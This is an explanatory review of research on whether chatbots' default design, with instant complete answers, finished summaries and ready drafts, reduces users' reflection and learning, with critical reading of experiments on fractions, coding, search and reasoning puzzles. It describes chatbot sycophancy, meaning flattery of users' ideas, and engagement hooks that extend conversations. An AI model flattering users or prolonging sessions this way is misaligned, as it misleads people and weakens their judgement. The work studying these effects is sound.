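# How the default design of chatbots may reduce reflection and independent thinking

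## What a chatbot does by default, and how that could reduce thinking

A general-purpose chatbot is a program that answers typed requests in ordinary language on almost any subject. The best known, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, had billions of monthly users between them by late 2025 (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026, *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*). A chatbot's default design is how it looks and behaves when the user has changed no settings and given no special instructions. Some researchers and designers argue that this default takes over thinking that people would otherwise do themselves.

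The concern is mainly about two activities, reflection and independent synthesis. Reflection means stopping to examine one's own question, reasons or position before settling on an answer. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) quotes the education reformer John Dewey, who described it as "overcoming the inertia that inclines one to accept suggestions at their face value". Independent synthesis means combining several pieces of information into a view or text of one's own.

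### The default exchange

A chatbot's page opens with an empty text box. ChatGPT has greeted people there with "Where should we begin?", which Carnegie Mellon University's *How are AI-embedded Products Changing the Way We Think?* describes as setting up an expectation of collaboration. The user types a sentence or two and within seconds gets a fluent, complete reply that they can copy unchanged into an email or a document.

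The argument about thinking concerns five features of this exchange:

- Instant answers. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, describe current assistants as optimized for "instant and complete responses", with refusals only on safety grounds.
- One finished summary. A search engine returns links to several sources, which the user has to compare. A chatbot returns a single text, and the choices about what to include and what to stress are already inside it.
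- Ready drafts. A request for a letter or an essay brings the whole piece in usable form, where a colleague might first have asked what the writer wanted to say.
- Agreement. Replies tend to accept the user's framing and to compliment the user's ideas. Researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts support.
- Offers to do more. Many replies close by proposing a next step, such as a shorter version or a set of slides. Ghosh and colleagues object that these menus give the user a choice about where to go next while rarely signalling that the answer just given is open to dispute. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for assistant behaviour, counts as an "engagement hook" any tactic that extends a conversation beyond what the user asked for. An offer of slides is a borderline case, since it may simply be useful.

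### A 300-word memo

Suppose an office manager has to write a 300-word memo on whether the office should move to a four-day week. The work involves six mental steps. The table shows who does each step if the manager works alone and if the manager pastes the assignment into a chatbot.

| Step | Manager alone | Manager with a default chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Decides whether "four-day week" means the same hours in fewer days or fewer hours on full pay, and whose interests count | The reply adopts one meaning, possibly without mentioning the other |
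| Gathering evidence | Looks at call logs and sick leave, asks colleagues, reads about trials elsewhere | The reply draws on training text or a web search; office records enter only if the manager supplies them |
| Weighing it | Sets easier hiring against unanswered calls on Fridays | The reply arrives with the balance already struck |
| Taking a position | Commits to a recommendation | The reply recommends, say, a six-month trial, and the manager accepts or changes it |
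| Wording it | Writes, then cuts to 300 words | The reply is the draft |
| Checking it | Rereads, and compares the figures with the records | The manager, if anyone |

The manager who uses the chatbot only has to ask and check, but checking has become harder because someone who never looked at the call logs has little to compare the draft with. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that a single polished reply leaves it to the system to compare perspectives, weigh trade-offs and look for gaps. Older software kept more of this work visible to the user. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues give the example of a spreadsheet, which makes its user write assumptions down as formulas.

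The default doesn't force this division of labour, though. The manager could do the first four steps and ask only for the wording, or could critique the draft rather than simply accept it. The memo might also be better than the one the manager would have written alone. Whether the manager has lost anything depends on the purpose of the task, which could be to produce a text, to reach a sound decision, or to be able to defend that decision in a meeting.

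### What the training counts

These defaults come partly from preference training, which trains a model to produce the replies that human raters or users score highest. Raters compare two or more candidate replies to the same request and mark the one they prefer, and training then makes similar replies more likely. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that this works well where people can judge success immediately, as with working code or a clear explanation. They are concerned with personal advice, but their reasoning also applies to the memo. A rater scores the memo when it appears on the screen. Training gets no usable signal about whether the manager could answer questions about it on Thursday or came to regret the recommendation, because that becomes known days later, if anyone asks. Retention targets and usage-based pricing also reward smooth sessions and return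 visits, even where less use would be the better outcome.

There is some evidence that people rate chatbot conversations differently right away than they do later. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asked people to rate a conversation when it ended and again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation. Over two weeks, eight participants produced 182 conversations, 71 of them with a second rating. Trust ratings changed, mostly downwards, and participants attributed this to things like checking outside sources. With eight people and a p-value of 0.045, this is weak evidence at most. *RLHS* (2025) compared ordinary preference training with training on feedback that takes simulated consequences into account. The ordinary method scored higher on immediate satisfaction but lower on ratings in hindsight and on actual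 usefulness to the user.

Both results concern the quality of the answer, which is a separate outcome from the user's own thinking. A user could look back on a memo and be rightly delighted with it without having thought about anything. A better-timed satisfaction score would therefore not fully fix the omission, which is one reason critics also look to company rules and other training goals.

Maggie Appleton argues against the uncritical default in an essay written several model generations ago, when GPT-4.1 and o3 were current. She responds to an article by the Princeton historian David A. Bell, who argued that chatbots undermine Enlightenment values because they follow the user's lead and compliment poor ideas. Appleton shares his irritation but thinks he judged the whole technology by ChatGPT's default behavior. To test this, she told Claude to act as a critical professor and asked it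 a deliberately vague question about what the men of the Enlightenment believed. Claude replied that the question was too broad and that the Enlightenment was not a unified school. It suggested narrower questions, such as how Voltaire's views on religious tolerance differed from those of his contemporaries.

So the chatbot could be critical, but it wasn't by default. Appleton complains that most people do not know they can change the default and would not write a good prompt if they did. She suggests a switch for critical feedback, or software that detects when a request calls for a sceptical reply, but she doubts that interface changes are enough while training rewards models for praising users. Even with her own custom setting, Claude kept telling her that she had "sophisticated insights".

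Appleton concedes that the ordinary reply to her question was more informative, and she expects most users to want that kind of reply most of the time. Her demonstration shows that a chatbot can challenge its user, but it doesn't show whether users think better as a result.

### The argument in four links

Critics often present the harm as one continuous process. Ghosh and colleagues, for instance, draw a causal chain that runs from single authoritative replies, through an illusion of authority, to weakened judgement and over-reliance, which means accepting a chatbot's output when it is wrong or when one's own judgement would have done better. They assemble the chain from existing literature and do not test it as a whole. Confined to thinking, the argument comes down to four claims:

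1. The default design lowers the effort a person puts into a task.
2. The effort that disappears includes thinking that mattered.
3. With less of that thinking, the person judges worse or has less skill.
4. Another design would avoid this at an acceptable cost.

Researchers can test each claim separately, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next. If the manager finishes in four minutes instead of ninety, effort has fallen, but the time saved may have come from typing and punctuation rather than thinking.

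Worse judgement and weaker skill also need separate treatment. Worse judgement affects the task at hand, such as today's memo, and the danger should shrink as chatbots make fewer mistakes. Greater accuracy doesn't prevent the loss of skill, because even a perfectly correct answer removes the practice. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about learners.

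The claim that an alternative design would be better is the easiest to neglect. Evidence that the default does harm does not show that a more demanding chatbot would do less harm, or that people would keep using it. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* proposes presenting several contrasting voices at once, but acknowledges that this brings back mental work that some users will find tiring. Design friction, which means adding effort, delay or limits on purpose to keep the user involved, has the same drawback.

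### Offloading and desirable difficulties

Cognitive offloading means using a tool, such as a list, a calculator or a chatbot, to reduce mental work. Grinschgl and Neubauer (2022), in *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology*, review studies in which people offloaded more when a tool responded quickly or needed fewer steps. This supports the claim that a fast, complete reply lowers users' effort, although the studies predate today's chatbots.

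*Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) shows the trade-off between speed and memory on a small scale. On a tablet, 172 students copied arrangements of 12 pictures from one window to another, with only one window visible at a time. They could memorise several pictures per look or offload by looking back repeatedly. Half the students had to wait two seconds each time they opened the window showing the original. These students looked at it 2.3 times per arrangement, against 3.6 for the others, and took 55 seconds rather than 49, excluding the waiting time. In a surprise memory test afterwards, they placed 7.1 of the 12 pictures correctly, against 5.9 for the others.

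In a later experiment in the same series, the researchers forced students to offload as much as possible, but students who knew that a memory test was coming made up almost all of the loss. A person's goal in the task seems to matter as well as what the tool does. However, copying pictures is very different from forming a view on working hours.

Much offloading does no harm. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* reports that external reminders can cut memory errors by a factor of ten or more in experimental tasks. Few people would benefit from memorising their appointments instead. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects evidence against the worry that technology weakens thinking. Two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' skills. Another, covering 57 studies and more than 400,000 older adults, linked technology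 use to a lower risk of cognitive impairment, though this may be partly because people stop using their devices as their cognition declines.

Generative AI may break the pattern of earlier tools, which took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their own thoughts. A chatbot can do the composing too. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) borrows the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output as one's own answer with hardly any scrutiny. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats the difference between chatbots and earlier tools as a hypothesis with limited early support, which seems right.

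It therefore matters which part of the task the user hands to the chatbot. Maier and colleagues distinguish asking for the complete answer, which they call answer offloading, from asking how to approach the problem. A manager who asks which questions a memo on the four-day week should settle still has to think the memo through.

Research on learning gives reason to expect harm from answer offloading. The psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" in 1994 for conditions that make practice feel harder and progress look slower but teach more. *A Special Issue Introduction* gives the examples of testing oneself instead of rereading and spacing out study sessions. Producing an answer oneself is another, and a chatbot's complete reply removes it. Bjork and Linn (2006) explain in *The Science of Learning and the Learning of Science* that performance during a lesson is a poor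 guide to what learners will retain. A learner who completes exercises easily with a chatbot therefore has little reason to be confident that the learning will last. But Bjork (2016) adds in *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning* that a difficulty is desirable only if the learner has enough knowledge and cues to succeed. A new employee who has never seen a staffing budget may learn more from a worked draft than from a blank page.

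### What researchers can measure

Unaided performance, meaning how well a person does a task after the chatbot is removed, is the most direct measure of skill. Liu and colleagues removed the assistant without warning, gave everyone the same final problems, and counted how many each person solved and skipped. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so a skip was a sign of giving up. Recall tests, like the one with the pictures, measure what people remember, which is narrower than what they understand.

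Neither measures people's judgement while they still have the chatbot. For that, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* suggests planting known errors in the material and counting how many of them people catch. In the memo, a researcher could insert a false figure for sick leave and see whether it reached the director.

Time spent on a task is easy to record but hard to interpret, because saving time may have no downside. People's estimates of how long they take are also unreliable. In a randomized trial described in the same review, 16 experienced programmers using early-2025 tools worked 19% more slowly with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

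Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities and found that those who trusted generative AI and used it routinely reported less reflection. The survey doesn't show whether routine use reduced reflection or whether less reflective students were more likely to become routine users. It also relied on self-report, which is easy to collect and can be hard to avoid when studying an inner habit like reflection, but students who had stopped noticing gaps in their own understanding could not reliably report that they had stopped.

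## Instant answers: experiments with fractions and reading passages

Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 people to test how people work after losing access to an assistant that answers instantly. In each experiment, one group solved practice problems with a chatbot and a control group solved the same problems without one. Both groups then solved three test problems unaided. The experiments therefore compare a fully helpful assistant with no assistant, and no group used a slower or less forthcoming one.

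### The tasks and the results

Experiments 1 and 2 used fraction problems such as (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. Solving this one by hand means finding a common denominator (8/12 + 3/12 = 11/12) and multiplying to get 33/60, or 11/20. Participants did 12 practice problems in experiment 1 and 11 in experiment 2. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could get the correct answer by typing a word or two.

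Experiment 3 used reading problems from practice material for the SAT, the American college entrance test. Each problem presented two short texts and asked how the writer of one would respond to the other, with four possible responses to choose from. In one problem, the first text described the conventional wisdom that either crows or ravens should have driven the other out of the cities they share. The second explained that the two birds keep to different places and hours. Participants did five problems with the assistant available and three without it, and the session took about 13 minutes.

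Pay did not depend on correct answers in any of the experiments, and participants could press a "skip" button. In the reading experiment, the researchers also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts that fast. In the instructions, they told the AI group that the assistant would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones.

| Experiment | People analysed (AI / control) | Test problems solved (AI / control) | Test problems skipped (AI / control) |
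|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 185 / 120 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2, fractions | 308 / 277 | 71% / 77% | No significant difference |
| 3, reading | 85 / 83 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The AI group solved fewer of the three test problems in every experiment. The average gap was about half a problem in experiment 1, a fifth of a problem in experiment 2 and two-fifths in experiment 3.

Liu and colleagues count a skip as a wrong answer, so the solve rate combines giving up with making mistakes. In experiments 1 and 3, extra skipping accounts for roughly half of the AI group's shortfall in solve rate, and extra mistakes account for the rest. Experiment 2 found a shortfall but no clear overall difference in skipping. The evidence that people scored lower after using the assistant is therefore firmer than the evidence that they gave up more, although the paper's title puts persistence first.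 The reading result also rests on few skips. Based on the skip rates, the AI group skipped about 20 problems and the control group skipped two or three.

### Uneven dropout

The analysis of Experiment 1 includes 185 of the 191 people assigned to the AI group, but only 120 of the 163 assigned to the control group. Randomisation makes groups similar on average, but losing a quarter of one group partly undoes this. If the people who left were mostly those who found fractions hard or dull, the remaining control group was stronger than the AI group and would have scored higher even if the assistant had no effect.

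By a rough calculation, the gap between the groups would disappear if the 43 people who dropped out would have solved only about 10% of the test problems. That seems very low, even for people who abandon a fractions exercise, given that the AI group solved 57%. Dropout probably explains some of the gap, but not all of it.

Experiment 2 was larger and better controlled. Participants did three pretest problems before they learned which group they were in, so the researchers could compare people of similar starting ability. Each group also lost the same number of people, 41. The difference in solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, as one would expect if dropout had inflated the earlier figure, and the smaller number is the better estimate for fractions. Among people who had solved all three pretest problems, the AI group still did worse, at 78% against 85%, but the difference in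 skipping was small and not significant.

In a similar check for the reading experiment, the researchers removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group, leaving 83 people in each. The gap remained, at 78% versus 89%.

### Asking for answers and asking for hints

In experiment 2, 61% of the people with the assistant mostly asked it for answers. Others asked for hints, such as how to combine fractions with different denominators, and some barely used it. Those who asked for answers scored lowest on the test and did worse than on their own pretest. Those who asked for hints did about as well as the control group.

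The groups ranked in the same order on skipping. Between pretest and test, the skip rate rose by 11 percentage points among people who had asked for answers, by 6 points in the control group and by 4 points among people who had asked for hints. The difference between people who had asked for answers and the control group was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

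Liu and colleagues assigned people to have the assistant or not, but participants decided what to ask it, so the results do not establish that hints are harmless and answers are harmful. Someone who wanted to finish quickly and collect a fixed payment would have been likely to ask for answers during practice and then skip problems during the test. The control group included people like this too, but the researchers could not identify them because they had no assistant to ask. Comparing the answer-seekers with the whole control group therefore means comparing mostly hurried people with a mixture of hurried and patient ones.

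According to flyingpenguin's *Skinner's AI*, a blog post that is otherwise very critical of the research, the answer-seekers, the hint-seekers, the non-users and the control group had indistinguishable pretest results. This makes a large difference in fraction skills between the groups unlikely, but a pretest of three problems is a much weaker measure of how badly someone wants to be done. The answer-seekers' decline from their own pretest also doesn't show that they lost any skill, because the test problems were harder. The pretest asked for single operations such as 2/3 × 1/2, while two of the three test problems needed several steps.

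People who ask an assistant for answers may differ from people who don't. To isolate the effect of the answers, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an assistant that gives answers or one that gives only hints. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did much the same in a school mathematics trial.

### Why the scores fell

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner after using the assistant. One is that using it changes their sense of how long work should take. After several problems that each took a few seconds, a fraction problem that takes two minutes with a pencil feels slow. Each problem a person hands over could then make the next unaided one feel more laborious and the assistant more attractive.

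The other is that people don't learn what they can do on their own. Someone who has just solved eight fraction problems has good reason to think they can solve a ninth, but someone who copied the eight answers doesn't, and may skip a problem they could have solved.

Both ideas are plausible, but solve rates and skip rates can't distinguish between them. Before the test, researchers could ask participants how long they expect a problem to take and how many problems they expect to get right. A shifted sense of time should affect the time estimates, and poor self-knowledge should make the predicted scores less accurate.

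A simpler explanation is that the control group had more practice. In both fraction experiments, the first test problem was (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, which was also in the practice set. The second test problem also included 2/3 + 1/4. Control participants who solved the practice problem had worked out 11/12 themselves a few minutes earlier, while participants who asked for the final answer didn't need to. Some of the gap may come from remembering that sum.

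Practice explains the reading result less well than the fractions result. The test passages were new, and answering five questions is unlikely to improve an adult's reading much, although the control group did get more used to the format. Less practice would still be a drawback of using the assistant, but a more ordinary one than a loss of patience, and a user could make up for it with a few exercises.

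The jolt of losing the tool is a more serious alternative explanation. In flyingpenguin's reading, Liu and colleagues trained people to expect a correct answer every time, took the tool away mid-task and measured their reaction. On this view, the low scores reflect withdrawal and are weak evidence of what the participants could do. This fits the fact that they were adults doing school arithmetic. Ten minutes of copying can hardly have made them forget fractions, so part of what changed was probably their readiness to use what they knew.

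Liu and colleagues tried to allow for the disruption. In experiments 2 and 3, the control group also had a sidebar, with tips on solving the problems, that was removed before the test. But losing tips is probably much less disruptive than losing answers, and in experiment 2 the tips were only worked solutions to the pretest problems, which everyone had already seen. A longer test would better distinguish disruption from a real loss of skill, because disruption should wear off after several problems. The researchers gave only three problems, immediately after removing the assistant, and they acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

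The two groups in experiment 2 also got different advice. The instructions strongly encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, but told the AI group to feel free to ask for hints, answers or solutions. Participants who reached the test without paper would have found multi-step fractions harder. This can't explain the larger gap in experiment 1, where the control group got no such advice, but it could have mattered in experiment 2, where the gap was only six points.

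### Programmers learning a new library

Most adults learned fractions and reading long ago, so these experiments mainly test whether people use skills they already have. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning a new one. They recruited 52 programmers, most of whom had been coding for at least four years. None had used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for the programming language Python that lets a program run several operations at once.

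After a short warm-up, participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the other was to write a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone had written instructions and could search the web. Half of them also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which could see their code and write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. Participants knew the quiz was coming, but the researchers asked them to finish the tasks as fast as they could and paid them all the same fee.

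Shen and Tamkin needed several attempts to keep their control group from using AI. In an early pilot study, 35% of that group used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Some participants in the fraction experiments may have cheated in the same way, although Liu and colleagues asked them not to and required answers as fractions to discourage calculator use.

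The programmers with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the quiz (p = 0.01), which is about 15% of the available marks, although the paper reports 17%. They finished the coding in about 23 minutes, compared with about 25 for the control group, but this difference was not statistically significant. However, everyone with the assistant completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people in the control group ran out of time.

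The largest gap on the quiz was in debugging, or finding out why code fails. The control group had more practice at this during the tasks, with a median of three errors per person, compared with one in the AI group. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio, such as starting an operation without telling the program to wait for it. Participants had to work out what had gone wrong before they could continue, and the quiz later covered the same ideas. Less practice is therefore a good explanation for the gap. The sudden loss of the tool is a weaker explanation, because participants had finished coding and expected a quiz.

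Some people in the AI group pasted in the assistant's code and others retyped it. Retyping took longer, but the two groups scored about the same on the quiz, so typing was apparently not the practice that mattered.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted participants by how they had used the assistant:

| Pattern of use | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
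| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the assistant fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Got code first, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

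The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33% on the quiz. The other twelve averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the control group. This resembles the split between answers and hints in the fraction experiment. However, five of the twelve high scorers asked the assistant both for code and for an explanation of it, so getting a finished answer may do little harm to someone who goes on to study it.

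The groups are far too small to support much more than that, and the 86% comes from two people. Participants also chose their own approach, and Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, says in its summary of the study that the patterns don't establish cause. Programmers who quickly grasped Trio may have asked about concepts because they understood enough to do so. Those who kept asking for repairs may have been lost from the start, which would explain why they were slowest and scored lowest. Some participants may also have known better what to ask the assistant. Shen and Tamkin asked how familiar participants were with AI coding tools, but did not measure how well they wrote their requests.

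sicpers.info's *Opinionated Read*, a programmer's critique of the paper, questions whether the quiz measured skill at all, since it came within minutes of the tasks and tested knowledge about the library. A better test might have been to ask participants to build something related with Trio a week later. Shen and Tamkin acknowledge this limit too. They expect coding agents, which do more of the work without being asked at each step, to reduce learning further. That is a reasonable guess, but they tested only a chat assistant.

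### Where the assistant helped

Access to a chatbot can also improve learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an analytical essay in supervised sessions. Students randomly given access to ordinary generative AI later scored 6.7 points higher on an unaided test than those who worked without it. *Coach not crutch* (2025) also reports evidence that AI can improve people's writing skill while reducing their effort, so less effort does not always mean less learning.

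Contractor and Reyes found that their students mostly asked for explanations, which fits the pattern in the other two studies. The task may have encouraged this, since students need to understand something about a new topic to write an analysis of it, while participants can fill in a fraction for a fixed payment without understanding it. The same fully helpful assistant could therefore do harm in one setting and good in another, depending on what people want from it.

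This makes it hard to predict what would happen if the assistant withheld answers. Liu and colleagues did not test a Socratic assistant, which replies with questions instead of answers, but they think the results for hint-seekers make the idea worth pursuing. They don't expect it to solve the problem on its own, because people would still be tempted to get the answer elsewhere. They would rather see developers change what models are trained to do.

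## Finished summaries in place of sources

Without a chatbot, people work out the answer to a fraction problem themselves, but they usually answer a question about the world by reading what others have written.

Suppose the office manager from the memo example searches for companies that have tried a four-day week. The results include a campaign group's report on a successful trial, a newspaper story about a firm that went back to five days, and a consultant's blog. The manager chooses which pages to open, partly based on who wrote them, and compares them. The companies in the trial cut hours without cutting pay, while the firm in the newspaper squeezed the old hours into four days. The manager then has to reconcile the two accounts, perhaps by deciding that they describe different policies, or that the trial went well because only keen companies volunteered.

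A chatbot's summary does all of this in advance, leaving the manager to read the result and decide whether to believe it. "Most companies that tried a four-day week kept it" could be accurate but omit that the companies were volunteers. A summary also makes it harder to judge who wrote the original material. One participant quoted in *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption* preferred searching because "at least with Google, I can verify the source".

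Search engines also do some of the selecting, because they rank the pages and a hurried reader may open only the top one. A summary should therefore be compared with the way people actually search, which is rarely a careful review of the evidence. NJIT's *Data Scientists Say It's Not You, It's Google* reports that people who follow the links in Google's AI-written summaries end up on very different websites from people who use the ordinary results below them.

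### Advice written from summaries and from links

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared learning from AI summaries with learning from web search in seven experiments with 10,462 people, published in PNAS Nexus in 2025. They theorize that summaries give people shallower knowledge, even when the core facts are the same, because readers no longer find and combine the sources themselves (abstract in Digital Scholarship, *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, 2025). Hedrih (2026) describes the main experiments one by one in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*.

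In the first experiment, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. They researched the subject with either Google or ChatGPT and then wrote the advice. ChatGPT and Google might have supplied different facts, so the second experiment ruled that out. Its 1,979 participants could type only one query, and whatever they typed, they got results the researchers had prepared. The information was identical, but participants saw it as a series of linked websites in half the conditions and as one summary in the style of ChatGPT in the other half.

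The third experiment also kept the company the same. Participants researched how to live a healthier lifestyle using either Google's ordinary links or its AI Overview, the summary Google places above the links.

People who learned from summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. They also put less thought and time into writing their advice and felt less ownership of it. Advice by people who had used links was longer, contained more original content and varied more from writer to writer. In a further experiment, 1,501 people rated advice from the third experiment without knowing how the writers had learned about the subject. They found the advice based on summaries less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

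The experiment with identical facts is the most useful of these because it rules out the explanation that ChatGPT left things out. But people with links also spent longer on the subject, so the experiment doesn't show that combining sources made the difference. Someone who studied the summary for as long might have written equally good advice. Researchers could test this by giving both groups the same reading time.

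The finding about originality also has a simpler explanation. Everyone who reads the same summary sees the same points in the same order and wording, whereas people with a list of links can open different pages, so their advice would differ more even if they thought no harder. The loss of variety in what people write matters if thousands of them ask the same question, but it is weak evidence of how much any one of them understood.

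"Depth" here is a judgement based on participants' own reports, human ratings and text-analysis software. A quiz on gardening a week later would measure knowledge more directly. Hedrih points out that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, so they had little reason to go beyond the summary. Later experiments in the series found the same pattern with topics that mattered to participants personally, which partly addresses this concern, but these people were still doing a paid task.

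Other evidence is mixed. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an earlier comparison in which people using ChatGPT for research reported less mental load, while those using a search engine engaged with the subject in more depth. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, review studies of browsing behaviour that link chatbot use with more individual exploration. Curious people may use chatbots more, so those studies don't show that chatbots cause the exploration, but they are evidence against the idea that people always stop searching once they have a summary.

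### Wrong answers in a reasoning test

Someone who hasn't compared sources may also be less likely to notice a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how often people accept a wrong answer from a chatbot. They coined the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an answer without examining it, and contrasted it with offloading, in which the person keeps control of the reasoning.

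Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would bring the total to $1.20.

In the first study, 121 people worked on puzzles alone, and 238 could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that appeared beside each question. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the correct answer on some questions, chosen at random, and confidently give the tempting wrong answer on the others. It added a short explanation in both cases.

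People opened the chat on a little over half of the questions. When they opened it and the answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. The widely quoted figure of 80% comes from this result, but it leaves out the 47% of wrong-answer questions on which people never opened the chat. Including those, people followed the wrong answer on about 42% of wrong-answer questions.

Even that figure overstates the assistant's influence. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and the planted errors were the ones that people tend to make anyway. The fairer measure is how far accuracy fell compared with having no assistant:

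| Share of puzzles answered correctly | No assistant | Assistant set to be right | Assistant set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Third study, no bonus or feedback | 42% | 69% | 31% |
| Third study, bonus and feedback | 64% | 81% | 46% |

In the first study, a wrong assistant reduced correct answers by about 14 per hundred questions. This suggests, by a rough calculation, that people who followed bad advice would have got the puzzle wrong anyway about two-thirds of the time.

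This also makes surrender hard to identify. Across the three studies, people who consulted a wrong assistant gave its answer in 73% of cases, and Shaw and Nave count all of these as surrender. That would include a participant who worked on the bat-and-ball problem, wrongly arrived at 10 cents and then saw the assistant give the same answer. The drop in accuracy shows that some people gave up a correct answer or never looked for one, but the final answers alone can't show how closely people checked the assistant's answer before giving it.

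The effect on confidence is clearer. People with the assistant rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. Without the assistant, they might have felt unsure enough to check.

Shaw and Nave then tested whether better conditions for thinking would help. In the second study, a 30-second limit made people less accurate overall but didn't reliably change how well they told good advice from bad. In the third, with 450 people, one group received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and was told after each question whether the answer was right. This group rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the group without incentives or feedback. It also followed correct advice slightly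 more often, so its members hadn't just become more suspicious of all advice.

That is a substantial improvement, but people who consulted the assistant when it was wrong still followed it more often than not. Participants also received the bonus and feedback together, so the study can't show which one helped. Part of the gain had nothing to do with the assistant, since people with the bonus and feedback also did much better on a question they had to answer alone.

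Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, separately varied how often an assistant was right and whether participants received feedback. Participants answered questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with the assistant before answering again. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%.

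These assistants were told to argue for a particular answer, so they were pushier than an ordinary chatbot. Still, the result suggests that people need to find out whether earlier answers were right before they can judge how much to trust the next one. A manager who reads a summary about four-day weeks may never find out whether it was right.

### Direct advice compared with other styles

People might scrutinise an answer more if it came in a different form. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people to judge whether 40 factual claims were true. Participants gave a first answer, could then ask for advice (which they did 77% of the time), and then gave a final answer. They learned immediately whether they were right.

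The researchers wrote the advice by hand, using evidence from Wikipedia, in eight styles with five claims assigned to each. One claim was that the series *How I Met Your Mother* is set in Los Angeles, but the evidence places the characters in Manhattan. In the direct style, which the researchers call "Oracle", the advice would state that the characters are in Manhattan. In the Intentional Misleading style, they added that the production company works mainly in Hollywood and asked whether the series wouldn't use a set there.

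| Style | What the advice did | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle (direct) | Stated the key evidence | Rose (p < 0.001) |
| Scaffold Explanation | Led step by step from evidence to conclusion | Rose by 22 points (p < 0.001) |
| Triggering Distrust | Mixed the evidence with absurd statements | Rose by 18 points (p < 0.001) |
| Information Distortion | Removed or altered a key detail | Rose by 13 points (p < 0.01) |
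| Intentional Misleading | Added a plausible but confusing argument | Rose (p < 0.05) |
| Alternative Framing | Added tangential facts and shifted the focus | Rise of 10 points, not significant |
| Interpretive Alternative | Raised competing interpretations | No significant change |
| Socratic Questioning | Asked about missing evidence | No significant change |

Overall, accuracy rose from 56% before advice to 72% after it. Sabouri and colleagues call the step-by-step style most helpful in one part of the paper and the direct style most helpful in another, so it is unclear which helped more. The step-by-step style took people about 12 seconds longer per claim. Questions took 18 seconds longer than direct advice and brought no clear benefit, a finding relevant to the Socratic assistants discussed later.

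Surprisingly, deliberately unreliable advice did not do significantly worse than direct advice. Sabouri and colleagues suggest that people who notice something wrong with the advice may examine the claim more carefully. But they compared only two of the unreliable styles, Triggering Distrust and Information Distortion, with the direct one, and the lack of a significant difference does not establish that the styles work equally well. The estimated odds ratio for Information Distortion was 0.74. If people were right 75% of the time with direct advice, they would be right about 69% of the time with distorted advice, which is not a negligible difference.

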